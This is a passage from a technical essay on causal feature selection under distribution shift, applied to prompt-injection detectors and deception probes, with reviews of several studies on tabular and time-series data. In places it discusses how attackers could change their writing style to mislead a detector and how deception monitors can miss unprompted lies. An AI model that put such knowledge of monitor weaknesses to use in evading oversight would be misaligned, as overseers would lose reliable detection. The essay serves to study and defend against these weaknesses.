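$$Y-\frac{A+K}{2}=\frac{1-a}{2}\,A+\Big(1-\frac a2\Big)N_Y-\frac12\,N_K .$$

The average squared error is the sum of the squares of the three coefficients, $1.5-1.5a+0.5a^2$. The causes-only predictor is $A$ itself, and its error is always 1.

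| $a$ | Error of $A$ | Error of $(A+K)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

In training, using the wording halves the error. It keeps helping until $a$ falls below about 0.38, so the wording can lose more than half its strength before dropping it would be better. At $a=0$ the wording is noise, but the predictor still gives it the same weight as the request. If attackers write more politely than everyone else, $a$ is negative and the wording misleads the predictor.

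### Changes with limits

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, note that a regression on the direct causes is unaffected by arbitrary interventions on the inputs, but that it isn't always the best choice in the worst case, for example when the model is linear and the interventions are bounded.

The model above is an example. Suppose $a$ can vary only between 0.2 and 1. The predictor $(A+0.2K)/1.04$ then has a largest error of 0.96, slightly below the causes-only predictor's error of 1, and no predictor can have a smaller error at $a=0.2$. So the best worst-case predictor still uses the wording, but gives it less weight. The causes-only predictor becomes the best only if $a$ can reach zero. In general, a cue that could only weaken should get less weight, and removing it is justified only if some change could make it uninformative.

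For limited changes, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case error of each subset of the stable inputs and keep the subset with the lowest error. They also give a graphical condition under which the full stable set is optimal, making this search unnecessary. Causal discovery can test whether the condition holds.

A developer may also care more about average performance. In the earlier detector example, the full Markov blanket was 2.5 points more accurate than $A$ alone before attackers changed their style and 15 points less accurate afterwards. If the change affects fewer than one in seven deployments, the full blanket is more accurate on average. Averages seem reasonable for accidental shifts, such as a new group of users, but they are a poor guide against attackers who can probe the detector and choose the style it handles worst.

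### Finding only some of the causes

The worst-case argument also breaks down if a cause is missing. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise},\qquad X_3=Y+\text{noise},\qquad X_4=Y+\text{noise}.$$

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, an intervention adds $t$ directly to $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, while the mechanism that generates $X_4$ stays the same. Predictors trained in the old environment have the following errors in the new one.

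| Inputs | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $2+t^2$ |
| $X_1, X_2$ (all causes) | $1$ |
| $X_1, X_2, X_4$ | $1/2$ |
| all four | $1/3+t^2/9$ |

Using all the features is best for shifts up to about 1.2. Beyond that, using both causes plus the stable effect is best, and has half the error of using the causes alone. Using only the causes is never best in this table, because the shift cannot change $X_4$.

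The top row is more worrying. If a developer has two training environments that differ only in $X_1$, invariant causal prediction returns only $X_1$, which is a true cause. But a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone does worse than one that uses all four inputs, whatever the value of $t$, because the unmodelled shift in $X_2$ adds directly to its error. The detector gets worse even though the selection procedure's guarantee of returning no non-causes holds. Kostin and colleagues attribute the often disappointing benchmark results of invariance-based methods both to the difficulty of identifying the invariant set and to the weakness of its predictions in a particular new environment.

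### Which way causation runs in safety labels

The detector example assumed that a cause of the label was available as an input. Whether this holds for real safety labels depends on what the label records. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the direction of causation in text "somewhat vexed". The text is an effect of the label if the writer had the label in mind, but a cause of it if an annotator chose the label by reading the text.

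| Label | How it arises | The input is mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's harm rating | the annotator reads the text and judges it | a cause |
| Whether an injection succeeds | the agent processes the text and acts | a cause |
| Attacker's intent | the attacker has a goal and writes the text | an effect |
| Model's deception | the model's deceptive state shapes its reply | an effect |

A dataset of only jailbreaks is harder to classify. Its label comes from how somebody collected the texts, which is probably closer to the writers' intent than to a reader's judgement.

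The causal direction matters because, as Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out, when a classifier predicts a label from its effects, the relation it learns changes with how common each label is. Suppose a certain evasive phrase appears in 90% of deceptive replies and 10% of honest ones. If half of all replies are deceptive, a reply with the phrase is deceptive with probability 90%. If only 1% are deceptive, the probability falls to 8%, even though the phrase is as common within each group as before. The probe's AUC would not change, but at a threshold chosen on balanced data, most of its alarms would be false. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct for this.

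When the label is an attacker's intent, its causes, such as a motive or an employer, lie outside the text. Selecting only features that cause the label would then leave the detector with no features, so it would give every text the same score.

For deception, selecting only causal features could be worse than finding no features. The causes available to a monitor include instructions and incentives in the prompt, so a perfect search for causes would keep an instruction to lie and discard the traces of the lie. Some deception probes, such as Kumar's, may already do this by accident. The worst-case argument does not hold here, because a monitor that uses only instructions lacks the causes of unprompted lies.

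For labels of this kind, *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) instead proposes searching over possible causes for one that reproduces the observation. The paper proves that this works if the causal mechanism is known and deterministic and the number of possible causes is finite. To classify a photograph of a cat, for instance, a computer could render objects from every angle until one matched. A deception monitor would need a comparable model of how a language model writes when it deceives and when it doesn't, and fitting that model would probably require the same scarce examples that probes need.

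They also give reasons why learning from effects often works anyway. The test data may resemble the training data, or the task may require only a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit a person meant to write rather than the person's full brain state. Whether a reply is deceptive is also a coarse property, so there is some reason to be optimistic about probes.

### What a correlation with one word shows

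Causal structure is hard to establish for text, so a developer might instead look for words that correlate with the label and treat those correlations as suspect. Eisenstein examines an earlier proposal to count every correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious. In his toy example, each restaurant review consists of a dish, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. The verb phrase and the adjective determine whether the review is positive.

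Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 20% of sushi reviews are. The dish then predicts the label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review leaves its sentiment unchanged. Eisenstein calls this property counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing an input feature alone never changes the label.

Correlation with the label is not only insufficient for a word to matter but also unnecessary. If half of all positive and half of all negative reviews contain a negation, "delicious" is equally common in both, because "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious" balance out. Neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses the label. Exact balance is rare, so almost every word will correlate with the label to some extent, and a rule that rejected all such words would leave very few.

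Eisenstein concludes that developers need knowledge of the task, but not a complete causal model, to decide which correlations are a threat. It is enough to know, for example, that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are. For a prompt-injection detector, a comparable fact is that wrapping a text in another dataset's template doesn't turn it into an attack. Eisenstein still expects non-causal correlations to be fragile in general, because word and topic frequencies change more easily between domains than word meanings do.

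### Two independence conditions

A developer who wants a detector to ignore formatting can test it directly by changing the formatting of each text and comparing the scores. Without such edited pairs, the developer can only test indirectly, by checking whether the detector's score is independent of the formatting. The kind of independence to check for depends on the direction of causation.

Let $f(X)$ be the score of a detector that is counterfactually invariant to formatting $F$, and suppose a hidden source influences both the formatting and the label $Y$. Then

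$$f(X)\perp\!\!\!\perp F\mid Y\ \text{ if the label causes the text,}\qquad f(X)\perp\!\!\!\perp F\ \text{ if the text causes the label.}$$

To see why, let $W$ be the part of the text that formatting doesn't affect. If the label causes $W$, then $W$ and $F$ are related only through the label, and conditioning on the label removes the relation. If $W$ causes the label, then $W$ and $F$ are unrelated, but both have a path into the label, so conditioning on it would create a relation between them.

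Imposing the wrong condition can make a detector much less accurate. Suppose the label is the attacker's intent, half of all texts are attacks, and a certain formatting appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless texts. A perfect detector flags 90% of the texts with the formatting and 10% of those without it. Requiring equal flagging rates for the two groups would rule this detector out, and no detector that met the requirement could be more than 60% accurate.

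Now suppose the label is a harm rating and that half of the texts from each of two sources contain an out-of-task request. Lenient annotators rate the first source and mark only the texts with the request as harmful. Strict annotators rate the second source, which has distinctive formatting, and also mark half of its other texts as harmful. A detector that responds only to the request flags half of the texts from each source, as it should. But among texts rated harmful, it flags 100% from the first source and 67% from the second. A developer who compared scores within each label would wrongly conclude that the detector relies on formatting.

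Formatting and label can also be associated because someone selected texts by both, as benchmark builders often do. If this selection is the only source of the association, the comparison within each label is correct even when the text causes the label. A developer therefore has to know how the dataset was built before choosing a condition to test or to enforce with a training penalty.

### Unstable inputs that still help

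A monitor usually has only a proxy for a cause, such as a sparse-autoencoder feature that tends to be active on out-of-task requests. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues study the case in which all causes and effects of the label are hidden and every input is a proxy. No set of inputs is then invariant, so a method that accepts only invariant sets would reject them all.

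The detector example shows the problem and a partial solution. Suppose $A$ is hidden, but we have one or two independent readings of it, each correct 80% of the time. In a second dataset, out-of-task requests rise from 50% to 80% of texts, and nothing else changes. The table shows how much the attack rate among texts with the same readings differs between the datasets, averaged over the texts in the second.

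| Inputs | Average change in attack rate (points) |
|---|---|
| none | 18 |
| one reading of $A$ | 11.5 |
| two readings of $A$ | 8.5 |
| $A$ itself | 0 |

An invariance test with enough data would reject each reading, but the detector is more stable with the readings than without them. Length, the most obvious shortcut discussed earlier, has the same statistical relation to $A$ in the example as one of these readings, so dropping length could make the detector less stable if $A$ isn't available.

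Mazaheri and colleagues measure instability as the information that the environment $M$ still carries about the label when the inputs are known, $I(Y;M\mid X)$. They calculate it in a simplified model where each link between variables either transmits information completely or fails. Let $q$ be the probability that at least one of the chosen proxies transmits the hidden variable $U$. If the environment influences $U$ and $U$ causes the label, instability is proportional to $1-q$, so each additional proxy reduces it. If the label and the environment both influence $U$, instability is proportional to $q$, so each additional proxy increases it. If each proxy transmits half the time, $q$ is 0.5 with one proxy, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three.

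Mazaheri and colleagues sort proxies into helpful and harmful ones by looking at examples that share a label. If two proxies are still dependent among those examples, they either reflect the same hidden variable or both reflect causes of the label. A developer who knows whether a few proxies are helpful or harmful can then classify the ones connected to them. When a proxy mixes both kinds of information, the method trains a separate model for each label to predict a helpful proxy from the mixed one, and uses the predictions as inputs in place of the mixed proxy.

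They tested this on US census data from nine states, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained the models on 2019 data and tested them on 2021 data, after the pandemic had changed commuting and access to Medicaid. Average accuracy was 68.8% with education, commuting time and Medicaid status, 69.2% with education alone, and 69.8% with education plus filtered versions of the other two. Accuracy was higher with the filtered inputs than with the original ones in five of the nine states. The gain was small, and the researchers had chosen the three inputs to make the effect easier to see.

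The theory assumes that the environment can change the hidden variables but not how proxies reflect them, and attackers can violate this assumption. They can shorten a request and still ask for the same thing, and its length would then no longer reflect $A$. A proxy is useful against attackers only if it is hard to change without also changing what they ask for.

### A few labelled examples from deployment

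So far the developer has had no labels from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues ask how much a few of them help when causal knowledge has narrowed the options to a list of candidate feature sets. Their theory covers linear regression. It starts by training one predictor per candidate set on the plentiful old data and then uses the new examples in two steps:

1. Train a predictor on half of the new examples alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none remain, use the new predictor.
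2. On the other half, form a weighted mixture of the remaining candidates, discard those too far from the mixture, and repeat until the list stops changing.

The procedure's success depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference in error between two candidates in the new environment. With two candidates, unlimited old data and a best candidate that is good enough, a number of new examples on the order of

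$$n\gtrsim\frac{1}{\Delta}$$

is enough to match the better candidate, subject to a minimum discussed below. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require on the order of $1/\Delta^2$. The discarding in step 1 also ensures that the result is never much worse than training on the new examples alone.

In the example with two causes and two effects, the margin between using all four inputs and using only the stable three is $|t^2/9-1/6|$. The margin is 0.83 for a shift of $t=3$ and 0.02 for $t=1.3$, so it takes about 40 times as many examples to tell which set is better at the smaller shift. Causal knowledge therefore helps after fewer examples when the shift is large. In simulations with four new examples, the procedure did worse than the best invariant set at medium shifts, and it did even worse when the list of candidates was longer. Using eight examples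 removed much of this loss.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the dependence on the margin. If the number of new examples is below a constant times $1/\Delta$, then even with unlimited old data, for any method there are environments in which its error exceeds the best possible by at least $\Delta/8$, with a probability that doesn't shrink towards zero. A method that must pick one of the two candidates does as badly as the worse one in such environments. With so few examples, the data look nearly the same whichever candidate is better. But the wrong choice adds at most $\Delta$ to the error, so a developer who can't tell the candidates apart doesn't lose much by choosing badly.

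These bounds don't require the candidates to be causal. Causal knowledge helps by narrowing the candidates to a short list that contains a good option, but sometimes it can't rule any out. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which the developer knows the full graph and which mechanisms will change, yet each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ inputs is the best choice for some possible new environment.

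For probes, the more immediate obstacle is the minimum number of new examples, which grows roughly as $d\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With the 4,096 activations in Fomin's experiments, $d\log d$ is about 34,000, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. A monitor that uses ten hand-labelled attributes would need far fewer examples.

One experiment used a tunnel with a lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. The old data came from three settings of the tunnel, and the task was to predict one sensor's reading after a strong intervention. The predictor with all inputs had the largest error, followed by anchor regression (a method designed for bounded shifts) and then invariant causal prediction. The two-step procedure had a low error with few new examples. Another experiment used data on gene activity in human cells. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature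 set there, probably because many unmeasured genes influence the measured ones. The researchers therefore had to use all 512 subsets of nine genes as candidates, without any causal knowledge to narrow the list.

In a third experiment, the closest to a monitor, Kostin and colleagues trained linear probes on the 512-number output of CLIP, a pretrained image model, to predict the lamp's brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. Ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation, which focuses on the worst training environment, produced very similar probes with high errors in the new environment. The researchers attribute this to training environments that were too alike and to the richness of CLIP's features. The two-step procedure, with 21 such probes as candidates, was the only method that moved successfully from the best candidate towards a probe trained on the new data as examples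 accumulated. Simply selecting one of the candidates sometimes did worse than training on the new examples alone. Brightness is much easier to label than deception, the results average only five runs, and the procedure used constants that the theorem doesn't cover.

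## Tests of causal feature selection on tabular and time-series data

In theory, dropping non-causal inputs helps if conditions change enough and the remaining inputs include the label's causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, checked how often this happens in real data, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with natural distribution shifts. In every task, classifiers that used all available features did at least as well in new conditions as classifiers restricted to causal ones. Later papers disagree about why. Two studies of weather and electricity demand found modest gains from causal selection.

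### Sorting features by hand

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features themselves, with help from published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the label and the reverse is hard to argue for. A larger group, "arguably causal", also includes features whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain, and features that may both influence the label and be influenced by it. They called a feature anti-causal if the label almost certainly influences it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

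In the diabetes task, the classifier predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal group adds obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking and similar features. Obesity, for example, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke are anti-causal because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance is also anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

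For seven of the tasks, the table shows the number of features in each group and the property that separates the training environments from the new one.

| Task | Environments differ in | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | body-mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Unemployment | education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
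| Income | region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | region | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |
| ASSISTments (solving an exercise) | school | 15 | 13 | 9 | none |

The conservative causal sets are incomplete. For hospital mortality, the set is essentially demographic (age, sex, ethnicity and body size) and contains nothing about the patient's illness. The worst-case argument for causal features holds only if the set includes every direct cause, so it doesn't apply here. Comparing arguably causal features with all features is a fairer test of whether non-causal inputs do harm, but in some tasks those two sets barely differ. In the sepsis prediction task, for instance, 39 of the 40 features are arguably causal.

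### All features against causal features

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. They tried 50 settings of each and kept the one with the best accuracy on validation data from the training environments. They then measured accuracy on new examples from the training environments (in-domain) and on examples from the environment left out (out-of-domain). They trained about 42,000 models for the main experiments.

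Using all features gave the highest in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy in all 16 tasks, and the arguably causal set beat the causal set in all 16. Both counts include some ties within error bars. Accuracy also varied little in some tasks. The out-of-domain results plotted for diabetes span only about one percentage point, even including a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, while those for income span close to 20 points. Nastl and Hardt report the same pattern across feature sets for balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight.

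A causal classifier might be less accurate overall but lose less when conditions change. To check this, they calculated the shift gap,

$$\Delta=\text{accuracy in the new environment}-\text{accuracy in the training environments}.$$

In seven of the 16 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal features. The reverse was true only for hospital mortality, where the classifier using causal features simply predicted the more common outcome. Classifiers using only causal features essentially did this in seven of the tasks. The drops with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

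Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features were no better in-domain than always predicting the more common class, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. The most surprising result is that adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

One reason may be that accuracy doesn't reflect evidence too weak to change the best guess. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes, and a symptom is three times as common among them as among others. A person with the symptom then has a 31% probability of diabetes, so the best guess is still "no" and accuracy doesn't change. If an independent risk factor is also three times as common among people with diabetes, a person with both has a 57% probability, and the best guess becomes "yes". An effect of the label can therefore improve accuracy when combined with a cause,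 even if it doesn't on its own.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. Adding any single leftover feature to the arguably causal set either kept out-of-domain accuracy similar or improved it, which is good evidence that no one feature was a damaging shortcut. They also tested 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks, and none significantly beat the full set except a few in ASSISTments, which uses data from an online learning program.

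All the exceptions in ASSISTments left out the same feature, the skill that the exercise tests (such as rounding). This is odd because the skill clearly influences whether a student answers correctly, and Nastl and Hardt do not resolve it. One possibility is that the new schools practise skills that were rare in the training schools, so the model had poor estimates of how hard those exercises are. A causal feature is useful in a new environment only if the training data show its effect at the values found there.

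### Algorithms that look for the causes

Automatic methods did no better than the experts. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks and the PC and FCI algorithms on 14 each. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one task, PC in four and FCI in one. In every case, the arguably causal features outperformed the features the algorithm chose.

Such sparse output is expected in theory, since PC often leaves edges without a direction and invariant causal prediction can return an empty set. When PC did return causes, some were wrong. For unemployment, it chose a person's occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year. Weeks worked is a consequence of unemployment, so a classifier that used it would rely on an anti-causal feature.

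Invariant risk minimisation and four related training methods need at least two training environments, so they were tested only on the eight tasks that had them. None of the methods beat ordinary training with the arguably causal features on any of these tasks. Their accuracy was usually between the results for causal and arguably causal features. The methods may have learned representations similar to the experts' selections, as Nastl and Hardt suggest, or they may just have been weak predictors.

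Nastl and Hardt argue that their results are consistent with the theory because real tabular data rarely meet its assumptions. In their simulations, causal features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy only after a strong shift. They also explain why models that use all features do well. If environments differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the relation between the label and the full set of inputs is the same in every environment, and so is the best classifier. Dropping an input can then hurt performance, because the remaining inputs may no longer account for the differences between environments.

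### The hidden-confounder explanation

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantage of using all features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In data on food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but the table has no column for those policies. Extra features can help by serving as proxies for the policies.

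A small linear example shows how. Let $U$ be a hidden confounder that has one value in each environment and a variance of 3 across environments, and let

$$X=-U+N,\qquad Y=X+2U,$$

where $N$ is noise with variance 1. Within any environment, raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1. But environments with a high $U$ have a low $X$ and a high $Y$, so a regression of $Y$ on $X$ in the pooled data has a slope of −0.5. The only observed cause of the label gets a coefficient with the wrong sign.

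We now add $W=U+\text{noise}$, again with noise variance 1. $W$ has no effect on $Y$, so a search for causes would drop it. The regression becomes $X/7+6W/7$, so the coefficient of $X$ is positive again, though still much too small. In a new environment with $U=6$, the average squared error is 11.25 with $X$ alone and 4.4 with both. Including $W$ helps as long as it still reflects $U$ in the new environment.

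Reddy and colleagues' general argument uses mutual information. Let $\Phi$ be the features a model uses, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $E$ the environment. They show that

$$
\begin{aligned}
I(Y;\hat Y)={}&I(\Phi;Y\mid E)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y)\\
&+\tfrac12\big[I(\Phi;E)-I(\Phi;E\mid Y)\big]+\tfrac12\big[I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\Phi)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term is the information the features give about the label within each environment, and the second is the part of the features' information that the prediction does not use. The terms in brackets describe how features and label vary between environments. The last quantity, $I(Y;E\mid\Phi)$, is called concept shift and is zero if the relation between features and label is the same in every environment. Reddy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding a proxy for the confounder increases the first term and reduces concept shift.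 They also claim that with hidden confounding the terms in brackets cancel, so a model should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

The second claim is doubtful. Both brackets always have the same value, because each equals $I(\Phi;Y)-I(\Phi;Y\mid E)$. Reddy and colleagues derive the cancellation from two inequalities. One makes the first bracket zero or less, and the other makes the second bracket zero or more (or the reverse, if the label causes the features). Both inequalities can hold only if the brackets are zero, so the argument assumes its conclusion. If a hidden confounder nearly fixes both a feature and the label in each environment, the feature predicts the label very well in the pooled data but reveals almost nothing about it within any environment, so the brackets are far from zero.

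Reddy and colleagues' evidence that real data contain such confounders is also flawed. They estimate concept shift at between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of their eight TableShift tasks. But the label in each task is binary, so it contains at most one bit of information (0.69 in natural-log units), and the environment can't carry more information about the label than that. Their measurements therefore don't establish that the real data are confounded, though hidden confounders are still plausible in all of these tasks, and proxies did reduce the error in data they simulated with a confounder.

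They also repeated the comparison of feature sets using the groups that Nastl and Hardt defined. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The paper says in one place that the averages cover eight tasks and in another that they cover six. XGBoost combines many decision trees. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments.

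| Method | In-domain: causal | Arguably causal | All | Out-of-domain: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

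For XGBoost, using all features instead of only the causal ones raises out-of-domain accuracy by 7.1 points, and 6.8 of those points come from the arguably causal features. Many of the arguably causal features are probably real causes that the conservative set left out, so confounders aren't needed to explain most of the gain. The remaining features, which a causal selection should drop, add only 0.3 points.

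For three of the five methods, the remaining features lower out-of-domain accuracy. For the neural network, they raise in-domain accuracy by 1.7 points and lower out-of-domain accuracy by 0.6, as a mild shortcut would. The differences are small, and these averages come from five random settings per method without tuning. Still, they make the result less uniform than the tally of 16 out of 16 suggests.

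### Whether these datasets could reveal a shortcut

Another reply is that the datasets don't test whether models rely on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examine accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models with higher in-domain accuracy also have higher out-of-domain accuracy. If models relied on cues that failed in the new environment, the models that exploited those cues best should do well in-domain and badly out-of-domain. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on such cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the pattern is therefore "misspecified" for testing robustness to shortcuts.

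The linear model of an attack detector in the previous section behaves this way. When attack-style wording loses half its strength, the predictor that uses it still beats the causes-only predictor, so a researcher with only this test set would conclude that the wording is safe to use.

Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they audited. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from two benchmark suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and a collection of online comments. It is therefore unclear whether the criticism applies to the 16 tabular tasks.

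The published results suggest that it applies to most of the 16 tasks. In all of them, the feature set with the highest in-domain accuracy also had the highest out-of-domain accuracy, up to error bars. Across the 15 combinations of method and feature set in the table above, the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.94. Part of this comes from invariant risk minimisation and VREx, which did badly everywhere, but without them the correlation is still 0.76. However, these accuracies are averages over several tasks, and the criterion concerns individual shifts. ASSISTments looks like an exception, since dropping a feature helped there. At least some relations with the label also changed in the two tasks where anti-causal features did extremely badly on their own.

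Averages can also hide such exceptions within a single dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down. The same search on the tabular tasks would show whether higher overall accuracy comes with lower accuracy for some group of patients or households. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

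If researchers follow the misspecification argument and accept only benchmarks in which shortcuts do harm, no benchmark can count as evidence that shortcuts are usually harmless. Nastl and Hardt asked how often natural shifts make causal selection worthwhile, and a dataset with mild shifts is legitimate evidence on that question. But Salaudeen and colleagues are right that such a dataset can't show which method would work under a harmful shift. Developers of prompt-injection detectors need to know that, because attackers can choose which cues to change.

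Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases where the harmful kind of shift did occur. In the first, researchers trained a model on hospital records to find pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, whom doctors could treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home because the model rated them low-risk would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk. In the second case, a hospital changed its record system in 2008, and models trained on raw measurements from earlier years lost much of their accuracy. Models that grouped the measurements into expert-defined clinical concepts stayed fairly accurate. The second case supports using stable, meaningful inputs, though nobody used a causal algorithm to select the concepts.

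### Forecasting tropical cyclones

The tropical cyclone study by Ganesh S. and colleagues is among the more favourable results for causal selection. They predicted a storm's maximum wind speed, lowest pressure and total rainfall one day ahead, using 260 storms in the north-west Pacific from 2001 to 2020, with 150 for training, 55 for validation and 55 for the final test. Their pooled version of the PC₁ algorithm chose the inputs from 3,978 candidates, and a linear regression or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) made the forecast.

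They compared this with the same models without selection, with randomly chosen inputs, with the inputs most correlated with the target, and with inputs chosen by their importance in a random forest. Another baseline was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which received every time lag. They scored the forecasts by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.

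For wind speed, linear regression with the inputs selected by PC₁ beat the LSTM on all three groups of storms, and beat linear regression without causal selection on the validation and test storms. Ganesh S. and colleagues report that random forests with causal selection beat those without it on the training and validation storms but not on the test storms. Overall, causal selection was only slightly better than selecting inputs by their importance in a random forest. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having fewer, well-chosen inputs, and a purely predictive method can provide most of that benefit.

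The test storms date from 2017 to 2020, but the training storms come from the whole period up to 2020, so the shift between them was probably mild. Ganesh S. and colleagues also used the validation storms to tune how strict the independence tests were. They warn that, because of unmeasured variables, the selected features may include spurious ones that might fail if conditions changed.

### Forecasting electricity demand

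Zhang, Mirallès and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting*, predicted household electricity demand in nine cities and regions of southern Ontario. Their models received a week of hourly data and forecast the next 24 hours. All versions used past demand, the calendar and the number of customers. They differed in which of eight weather variables they added:

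- none
- all eight
- five chosen by a non-causal filter, which ranks variables by mutual information with demand and drops near-duplicates
- three chosen by the PCMCI algorithm: air temperature, surface temperature and precipitation

PCMCI dropped the radiation variables that the filter had kept. This makes physical sense because sunshine affects demand for heating and cooling largely by changing the temperature.

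Zhang and colleagues tested three neural networks, GRU, TCN and PatchTST, which process sequences in different ways. The next table shows each network's percentage error, averaged over the nine places.

| Network | No weather | All weather | Non-causal filter | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 5.84 | 5.87 | 5.69 | 5.52 |
| TCN | 5.80 | 5.75 | 5.70 | 5.64 |
| PatchTST | 4.74 | 4.78 | 4.73 | 4.59 |

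PCMCI has the lowest average error with every network, but it beats the non-causal filter by at most 0.17 points, and the choice of network affects the error far more. PCMCI's advantage also varies by place. Zhang and colleagues report that PCMCI has the lowest error in more places than any other feature set with GRU and PatchTST, and that it ties with the filter at four places each with TCN. But their TCN count includes Hamilton for PCMCI, although the version without weather had the lowest error there. The correct TCN count is four places for the filter and three for PCMCI.

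They also tested the Toronto and Ottawa forecasts in extreme weather. They trained on data up to March 2023 and selected 24-hour periods from the following year in which most hours had a temperature or precipitation below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. The table shows percentage errors for these periods.

| City | Network | No weather | All weather | Non-causal filter | PCMCI |
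|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | GRU | 6.43 | 6.87 | 6.48 | 6.66 |
| Toronto | TCN | 6.24 | 6.30 | 6.10 | 6.31 |
| Toronto | PatchTST | 5.70 | 6.84 | 6.64 | 5.70 |
| Ottawa | GRU | 9.70 | 7.40 | 8.93 | 9.74 |
| Ottawa | TCN | 7.31 | 6.83 | 6.89 | 7.05 |
| Ottawa | PatchTST | 6.73 | 6.60 | 7.13 | 6.24 |

Zhang and colleagues' results are weak evidence that causal selection improves robustness. They conclude that it does because PatchTST with PCMCI's variables had the lowest error in both cities. Its absolute error was 4.8% below the next best in Toronto and 4.5% below in Ottawa. But PCMCI's variables were never the best for the other two networks, and for GRU in Ottawa they were the worst of the four options. Averaged over the six combinations of network and city, using all the weather variables gave the lowest error (6.81, against 6.95 for PCMCI). In Toronto, PatchTST had the same percentage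 error with no weather data as with PCMCI's variables.

Extreme weather is also an unusual test of a causal method because the variable that changes most, temperature, is itself a cause of demand. A model has to extrapolate the effect of temperature to values it has rarely seen, and removing indirect variables doesn't help it do that. The test would have been closer to the theory if the link between radiation and temperature had changed while the effect of temperature on demand stayed the same.

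### Why the studies disagree

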